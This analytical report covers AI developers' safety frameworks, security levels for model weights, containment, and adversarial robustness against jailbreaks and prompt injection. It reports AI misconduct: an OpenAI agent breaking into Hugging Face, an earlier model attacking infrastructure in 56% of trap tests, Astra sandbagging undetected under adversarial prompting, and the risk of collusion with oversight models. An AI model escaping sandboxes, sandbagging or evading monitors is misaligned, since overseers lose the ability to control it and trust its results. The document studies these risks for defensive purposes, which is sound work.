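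*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, welcomes the framework's prominent treatment of misalignment during internal use, which the first version barely addressed. But it finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate, objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that any safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection about certainty is strong because OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two reviewers could both follow the framework yet disagree about whether the same jailbreak results meet that standard.

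OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. The argument for this clause is that withholding help from a terrorist does little good if he can get the same help elsewhere. The argument against it is that the other developer could have a similar clause, so each could keep lowering its safeguards in response to the other, though the duty to stay more protective at least limits how far each can go.

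Version 2 also changed what a high level means for release. In 2023, OpenAI barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" with its safeguards on, and further development of any that still scored "critical". Now a model keeps its label regardless of its safeguards, which OpenAI judges separately. OpenAI could therefore label Astra Critical and put it on sale two days later.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

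Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (now version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026) was a set of thresholds that each triggered stronger safeguards. That month's rewrite kept thresholds but added Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models together, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for its safety work. OpenAI's reports each cover a particular deployment, whereas a combined report can show risks that build up across several models, even when none looks alarming alone.

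Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds for AI research at different rates of progress. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's indicator for its Critical level requires five times the pace of 2024. The baselines differ, so the figures can't be converted exactly, but Anthropic's threshold appears to come much earlier. Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could take "doubling" to mean the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The difference matters because if researchers become twice as productive but have no more computing power, progress may speed up by much less than double.

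In March 2025, Anthropic added a biological threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for making new chemical or biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, so the companies' test results are not interchangeable, since a model can help a state laboratory without helping a novice who lacks basic laboratory skills.

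The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. At OpenAI, "Critical" means the higher of two levels, so a reader who assumes DeepMind uses the word the same way will overestimate how alarming a DeepMind finding is. DeepMind's update also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

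### Astra reaches Critical

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the label in February 2026 as a precaution. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was also rated High. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

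OpenAI published the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI didn't rely on this score because the model might have seen benchmark material in training. Its staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had asked it about and that V8's maintainers didn't yet know about.

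Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is impressive evidence, though the published examples cover fewer systems than the word "many" suggests. OpenAI may have had more that it didn't publish. If it labelled Astra Critical too early, the main downsides were delay and extra protection, whereas labelling it too late could have given any subscriber a powerful hacking tool.

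### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't contain that standard. Its appendix sets out controls and sample safeguards for High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

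In August, before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI tightened the protection of the model's weights and its network access, and required isolated test environments and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the failure of one supporting service should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

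On 1 September OpenAI said its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from causing severe harm and be able to "rapidly detect and contain" unauthorised actions by the model that could cause it. These requirements have no pass marks, so nobody outside the company could use them to determine whether Astra had met a Critical standard or fallen just short of one.

OpenAI did not publicly announce a complete halt. It had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August it paused only the Astra work that did not meet the new controls, and other Astra training and testing continued. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, then restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

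Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began with the finding on 1 September, and that it had specified the necessary controls by then. On that reading it complied, provided a series of blog posts counts as specifying a standard. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without a definite finding. If it had applied the same precaution to Critical, the duty would have begun on 7 August, when the company was still working out its requirements. Eleven days later it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" them. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra development for at least part of August, but it did not. The stricter reading works better in practice, because a company has a reason to postpone a definite finding if the duty begins only once it makes one.

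OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework first, and it did not. It had not promised to, but the framework is where an outsider would look for the Critical standard.

The release had to meet the same standard as a High model, which is that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI judged that they did. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Part of the evidence came from traps based on the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

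### When tests underestimate a model

The main objection to capability thresholds is that a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and someone may find a better method soon afterward. OpenAI therefore treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

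A model might also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection in adversarial tests where researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. The tests don't show that it does so unprompted. Because sandbagging makes a model look weaker, it casts doubt on findings that a model is below a threshold, which are the findings that let a company do without safeguards. It doesn't undermine the finding that Astra is Critical at hacking.

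Developers may fail to monitor a dangerous model if they underestimate its capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

When testers can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, developers usually treat it as crossed. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex and partly with Astra, which got the strictest security controls before the formal finding. The precaution uses computing power and annoys customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. A more serious weakness is that the precaution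 depends on somebody suspecting the model, which nobody will do if the tests make it look harmless.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem by tying a reporting requirement to a comparison with an earlier model. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Staff can usually tell whether a new model is better than an old one more easily than whether it would double the pace of AI progress. OpenAI now uses a similar trigger, requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this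 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that is meant to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. Under Version 2, OpenAI mostly assesses what a model can do and then requires protections before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, when few of those protections applied.

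The replacement seems likely to rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that its own documents could not yet match the rigour of those in aviation and nuclear power, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

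When safeguards depend on a capability threshold, weak evidence of danger can leave a model with fewer of them. A safety case instead requires evidence that the model is safe, so the work should stop if that evidence is weak. Staff still have to estimate the model's abilities, because an argument that a sandbox will contain the model depends on how good it is at breaking out.

By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that a central system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had apparently not yet published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, so the public version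 was still the April 2025 text, which has no Critical standard.

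## Security: protecting models, data and infrastructure

OpenAI's framework requires security controls whenever a model is rated High in any category, even if it requires no other safeguards. Most other safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and security staff are responsible for keeping that control. They have traditionally worried about intrusion by outsiders and theft by insiders, and in 2026 they also had to worry about models escaping.

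### What there is to steal or damage

A model's weights embody the algorithms, data and computing power that went into training it, as OpenAI explained in a passage that the news site The Decoder quoted. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for the training.

Training code is the software that produces the weights. Algorithmic secrets are methods that make training cheaper or models better, such as a recipe for mixing different kinds of data. Stolen methods help a rival build its next model, whereas stolen weights only give it a current one. Methods are also harder to guard, because researchers can remember them when they move to a new employer. Insiders can take files too. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year while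 he worked there.

Customer data includes conversations and the documents users upload. A leak can seriously harm those users but doesn't make the model more dangerous, so safety frameworks cover customer data only briefly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does, however, include it among the company's critical assets, alongside weights and training data.

The training environment includes the computers on which staff train and test models, and the software and passwords they use to do so. An intruder there could do damage without stealing anything, for example by altering the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it is given a particular phrase. Developers do guard against tampering. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for instance, called for measures to ensure that only trusted code and hardware go into building a model. But its test of success was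 whether the company could stop people from stealing weights. It had no comparable test for sabotage, which may be harder to notice than theft.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which it can collect through ordinary customer accounts. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distill its models. OpenAI's *Security* news index lists a 30 September post about disrupting one coordinated campaign. OpenAI calls this security, but encrypting the weights doesn't prevent distillation, and staff who look for suspicious accounts have a better chance of catching it.

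### Why theft undoes the other safeguards

A thief running stolen weights avoids the developer's classifiers and account bans, and can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with publishing weights, writing that its red-teaming tests might be impossible to pass if untrusted users could fine-tune the model freely. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should survive theft better, because the thief would have to teach the model that material.

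Theft of a model is also permanent, because the developer can't repair or recall a copy on someone else's computer. When a user finds a jailbreak, the developer can repair the safeguard on its own servers, which protects the public from everyone who tries the same trick.

GPT-6 Cyber is an example of what a thief could gain. OpenAI rates the model Critical for hacking and offers it only to vetted customers, but this vetting protects the public only as long as OpenAI controls every copy. According to CNA, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown.

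To run a stolen model, however, a thief needs specialised chips and people with the skills to operate it. This rules out many amateurs, though a criminal group could rent computing power. A stolen model also falls behind as developers release better ones, but it remains just as able to help with a weapon, and the thief can keep improving it. Anthropic left some margin in its 2025 tests in case somebody stole a model in the following months and made it more capable.

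Frameworks therefore tie security to what a model can do. Protecting every experimental model against theft by a foreign state would slow research for little benefit, but waiting until release to secure a dangerous model would leave it exposed throughout testing. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that needed stronger security had to have it before the company could train anything equally capable. Once the security was in place, training could continue even if the safeguards against misuse weren't ready. If Anthropic could neither meet the standard nor use an equivalent temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, it had to delete the weights.

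### RAND's five security levels

A promise to keep model weights secure means little unless it specifies which attackers it covers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
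|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

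The budget for an attack grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The same intelligence agency can appear in either of the last two rows, depending mainly on how badly it wants the weights. A developer may therefore need better security after training a better model, even if attackers have gained no new skills.

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside experts to attack the defences. These measures help at several security levels, but the researchers concluded that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. For example, a company can't do much on its own about a foreign agency that intercepts its equipment before delivery.

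The levels describe likely results, so it is hard to prove that a developer has met one. A developer can learn something useful about SL3 by hiring ten skilled people to spend several months trying to steal its weights, but it can't rehearse an attack by a thousand people with a billion dollars.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* stresses that each developer's policy takes its own approach despite their common elements. OpenAI mostly lists security practices, Anthropic named the attackers it meant to stop, and Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security levels.

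OpenAI sets out its security practices for High-capability models in Appendix C.3 of the Preparedness Framework. Staff get only the access their jobs require, and must log in with multi-factor authentication from company-managed devices. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Security teams watch for intruders around the clock, and independent auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI also promises layered defences, so that an intruder who gets through one barrier meets another.

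The security section of the Frontier Governance Framework is more specific about weights. OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit between machines, and logs access in detail. It also requires more than one person to approve access, whereas Appendix C.3 says only that access "may require additional approvals". A second approver can stop a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen one employee's login. OpenAI limits how quickly authorised staff can send requests to the systems that hold unreleased weights.

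Encrypting a model in storage and transit doesn't protect it while it runs, because a chip normally has to work with the decrypted numbers. Nevo and colleagues recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it. OpenAI called for trusted computing on AI chips in 2024. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't list this protection, but the company says the list is incomplete, so it may already use it.

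Neither OpenAI document specifies how capable an attacker the controls should be able to stop. Appendix C.3 refers only to "external and internal adversaries", which could include anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service. Two companies could have every control on OpenAI's list and still be at different RAND levels, depending on how well each had built them.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The standard was meant to protect against political hackers, criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some of the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's levels aren't defined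 by RAND's, but these exclusions put ASL-3 somewhere near RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3).

Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps beginners. It is less convincing for a state that wants the model for another purpose, such as speeding up its own AI research. A state might also guard the stolen copy badly, so that a criminal group ASL-3 was supposed to stop could get it.

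Anthropic promised controls against "basic" insider risk but, more surprisingly, excluded "sophisticated" insiders. The policy defined these terms by access rather than skill. A basic insider had no access to the systems that process weights, while a sophisticated one had permanent access or could request temporary access. So the standard left out the employees best placed to steal the weights. The previous version of the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The narrower promise took effect eight days before Anthropic activated the standard.

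Anthropic did have controls that would hinder such an insider, including approval by several people. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The files are large, so the limit would give staff more time to notice a theft. The exclusion meant Anthropic didn't have to show that these controls would be enough.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected later models to need an ASL-4 standard that could prevent theft by state-level attackers. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that a single company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and cited RAND's conclusion about SL5 as an example. Its first Frontier Safety Roadmap instead set goals, including research into unconventional ways of protecting information, and central records of AI development that AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic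 described these as public goals on which it would grade its own progress. This approach lets it attempt things it isn't sure it can achieve, but outsiders lose a fixed standard that it would have to meet before continuing.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security broadly in line with SL2 for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, hacking or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate that research. This order makes sense if the worst result of a theft is that a rival uses the stolen model to build more dangerous ones.

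The two companies set very different security levels for models that could help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 was meant to stop organised crime, whereas the other company's SL2 should stop one professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000. Anthropic's choice seems safer, because the main worry with such models is terrorists, who could hire a more capable hacker than SL2 is meant to stop.

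DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, since one developer's security achieves less if a competitor lets an equally capable model leak. This is a good argument for common standards, but it also gives each company an excuse to wait for the others. A recommendation to the industry is also a weaker commitment than a promise from DeepMind about its own security.

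### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers whether it manages information security in an organised way. These outside audits are useful evidence that the controls exist and that staff follow them, but the public can't learn from them whether a criminal syndicate could steal the model weights. Both audits are common, and software companies with far less to protect have them too.

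OpenAI says it will periodically publish summaries of its security findings and key figures from its audits. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned independent tests by well-known experts but promised to share the audit findings only with management. Companies have good reason to keep the details secret, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief. They could still publish what kind of attacker the testers imitated, how long the testers had, and whether they reached the model weights, so that outsiders would not have to rely mostly on trust.

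OpenAI's new assessment programme doesn't fill this gap. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models and their risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on alignment, monitoring and what happens inside models during training. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. This work is relevant to containment, but none of the four is tasked with assessing whether someone could steal the weights.

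The assessors also have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in September when he promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

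Security may justify some of these limits, since each additional person with access to unreleased models or source code could leak them. But the limits also reduce what the public can learn. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say when a redaction or refusal has weakened its conclusions.

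### The model as a possible insider

An AI agent may look for a way around a restriction that keeps it from reaching its goal. Traditional security doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the software inside a company's network does what its owners tell it to unless an attacker has tampered with it.

Two OpenAI frameworks classify the containment of models differently. The Preparedness Framework lists sandboxes and limits on internet access among its safeguards against a misaligned model, separately from the security controls. The Frontier Governance Framework lists sandboxing under "Insider threats", alongside employee screening. That heading probably comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which counts theft and sabotage by models among insider threats. OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents,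 and a model that escaped its test environment could plausibly fall under both.

Many of the controls that protect against insiders also apply to models. Developers should give a model under test, like a new employee, only the permissions it needs, prevent it from approving its own requests, and log what it does. Blocking most outgoing connections from a training cluster makes it harder for a thief to send weights out and for a model to reach the internet.

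But a company can't check a model's criminal record or deter it with the threat of prison, as it could with a human employee, and hundreds of copies of the model may be working at once. Developers therefore have more need to monitor a model than a person. They can also monitor it much more closely than would be acceptable with a person. Staff can put the same model through a thousand tests, record every command it runs and shut it down without notice. They can often read its reasoning too, though this helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is trying to do.

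OpenAI tightened containment after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It first paused work by its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI said that by 18 August it required stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It was also removing services shared by many jobs and reducing permanent access rights.

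Since 1 October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages and can communicate only with authorised agents. Training offline could leave them less prepared for the real web, which changes constantly and includes people trying to deceive them. OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. It will consider restoring broader access when its safeguards improve, but hasn't said how much they would need to improve.

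OpenAI's red-teaming agents have already found weaknesses in the new isolation, and the company says it has fixed them. The testing was useful, but finding these weaknesses suggests there may be more. In November OpenAI wrote that the July incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and that it now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

Containing a model takes several teams. Security staff can build the barriers, but they need preparedness staff to tell them how good the model is at hacking, alignment staff to tell them what it is likely to attempt, and researchers to tell them which unusual actions are part of the experiment. OpenAI's alarm system, for example, alerts the safety, security and research teams together when it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary.

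OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so some automation seems unavoidable. But it creates a new risk because the defending model may have the same flaws as the model it watches. The Preparedness Framework lists collusion with oversight models as one way a model might undermine its safeguards. A developer that relies on AI models for defense therefore needs barriers that work even if those models fail.

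### Whether current security would stop a state

Developers' public commitments don't claim that their security would stop a state attacker. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded states that deliberately target the company, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* described the highest security level as impossible in 2024, and OpenAI's published controls don't specify that they must stop a state. People disagree about how much this matters.

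Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading American AI companies protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China. He worried about algorithmic secrets as well as model weights, because a state with both the methods and enough chips could train its own models. He wrote before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and before OpenAI introduced its latest controls, so his description of ordinary start-up security is out of date. His argument about states is harder to dismiss, because neither company has published a security standard that would address it.

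There are reasonable arguments for accepting weaker protection. A capable state may be able to build a similar model itself, or distill part of one through ordinary accounts, so stealing the weights might only save it time. Very strict security also slows down researchers, including those working on safety, because they have to work on isolated machines and wait for approvals.

Two things have weakened these arguments since 2025. First, models can now do more for a state. A government with its own biological weapons programme may not need a chatbot that helps beginners, but it would probably want a model that finds hundreds of unknown flaws in widely used software. A model that speeds up AI research would be even more useful. Anthropic recognised this in its 2025 policy, which required at least protection against states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

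AI has also changed which groups can carry out state-level attacks. The ability to develop new attacks using unknown flaws was rare when Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups for having it. A criminal group with access to a model like GPT-6 Cyber could acquire some of that ability. Defenders benefit too. CNA reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the system's maintainers, with proposed patches. But maintainers need time to check patches and users need time to install them, and an attacker can still get in through a single computer that hasn't been updated.

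A model's security also depends on where the developer stores it. The developer's engineers may encrypt the files and check every login, but a government controls the territory where a data centre stands and can send people into the building. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same standard. In its plans for partnerships with other countries, OpenAI says it works with US agencies, including those that oversee export controls, to ensure high standards of security.

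Security that is not designed to stop state attackers is much harder to justify for a model that its own developer rates Critical for hacking than it was when the main danger was a model that might help a novice. OpenAI now offers models rated Critical to customers but still has not published a security standard for that level.

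## Adversarial robustness: safeguards that hold against attackers

OpenAI sells access to models it rates Critical for hacking. Unlike a thief, a customer can try to misuse these models without breaking in, as often as they like, so OpenAI needs safeguards that work against people with legitimate access.

Adversarial robustness is about worst-case performance, meaning how a system does on the input that suits an attacker best. Developers usually judge a product by its average performance, so a chatbot that answers 999 of 1,000 ordinary questions well counts as good. The average matters much less under attack, because the attacker chooses the question and will look for one the chatbot handles badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines adversarial robustness as the resistance of a system's safeguards to deliberate attempts to get around them.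 Under that definition, a system can be robust even if its model fails under attack, provided that another safeguard catches what the model lets through.

### The min-max objective

The mathematical definition comes from research on image recognition. Researchers had found that they could alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and make a neural network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a network that resists this would have to achieve. (This is the same Mądry who later led OpenAI's Preparedness team.) Their training objective fits on two lines:

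$$W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, W_{\theta}(x,y)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which the developer controls.
- $x$ is an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of real inputs and labels that they come from.
- $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes he may make.
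- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- $W$ is the worst loss that the attacker can cause on one input.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the inputs.

In the first line, the attacker picks the change from $\mathcal{S}$ that maximizes the loss on a photograph. In the second, the developer looks for the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training is the same problem without the "max". Because the objective averages over photographs, a model can score well while a few photographs remain easy to attack.

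If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model. This guarantee is hard to obtain because nobody can try every change. Mądry and colleagues searched for attacks from many random starting points and kept finding ones of about the same strength, which they took as evidence that similar searches would not find much stronger ones. Their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks they tried. For small colour photographs the figure was only 46%, even though the set of attacks was simple.

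The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, similarly notes that the common practice of adding examples of attacks to the training data offers no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

### From altered images to language models

For images, researchers can define $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes an attacker may make, in one line, for example by limiting the change to each pixel to a small fixed amount. Nobody can do this for a language model, because an attacker can write anything, in any language, over any number of messages, and the text doesn't have to resemble an innocent request.

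The other symbols also become less clear. A stop sign has a correct label, but someone has to judge whether an answer about chemistry gives a stranger too much help, so $L$ now depends on a grader and marking rules. A language model can also get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, so the developer has to count unnecessary refusals as failures too, which the original formula didn't require.

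In practice, developers replace $\mathcal{S}$ with the attacks that their own testers and programs can come up with. If we call that smaller set $\mathcal{A}$, then

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{A}} L \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L$$

so the real worst case is at least as bad as the one in the test, and possibly much worse. Preparedness staff have a similar problem, since their tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

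OpenAI generates many of its attacks with GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, and trains the model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. It also tests the model against attackers not used in training, to check whether its resistance generalizes beyond GPT-Red's attacks.

### Who attacks and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, and it mostly endangers other people, such as the victims of a weapon the user wants to build. Prompt injections come from outsiders and usually put the user at risk, because they can cause the user's agent to leak private files or make an unapproved payment.

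OpenAI calls the attack above "indirect" prompt injection. It also recognizes a "direct" kind, in which a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or from the business that built the product. For example, a shopper might talk a store's chatbot into ignoring its refund rules.

| Attack | Attacker | Likely victim |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The public |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The business that runs the product |
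| Indirect prompt injection | Whoever wrote something the model reads | The user |

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections need different defences. Developers can respond to a jailbreaker by monitoring the account, restricting what the user can ask or banning the user. None of these measures helps against an indirect injection, because the account belongs to the victim. But the victim also wants to stop the attack, so the agent can ask for confirmation before it spends the victim's money.

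Developers can also tolerate fewer successful prompt injections than jailbreaks. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs good answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once may not help much, whereas a single successful injection can empty a bank account.

### A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts

Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the others. The probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is

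$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so the attacker gets through at least once with a probability of about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it rises to 95%. To keep the risk down to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the filter would have to stop about 99.999% of them.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, and published test results allow a rough check. The security firm Gray Swan tested prompt injections on Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for one attempt and for a hundred. VentureBeat reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models. The last column of the table shows what we would expect if attempts were independent.

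| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

In every row, attackers succeeded less often than they would if their attempts were independent, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed one time in ten on half of a model's tasks and never on the other half, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average. A hundred attempts will break nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate rises only to about 50%.

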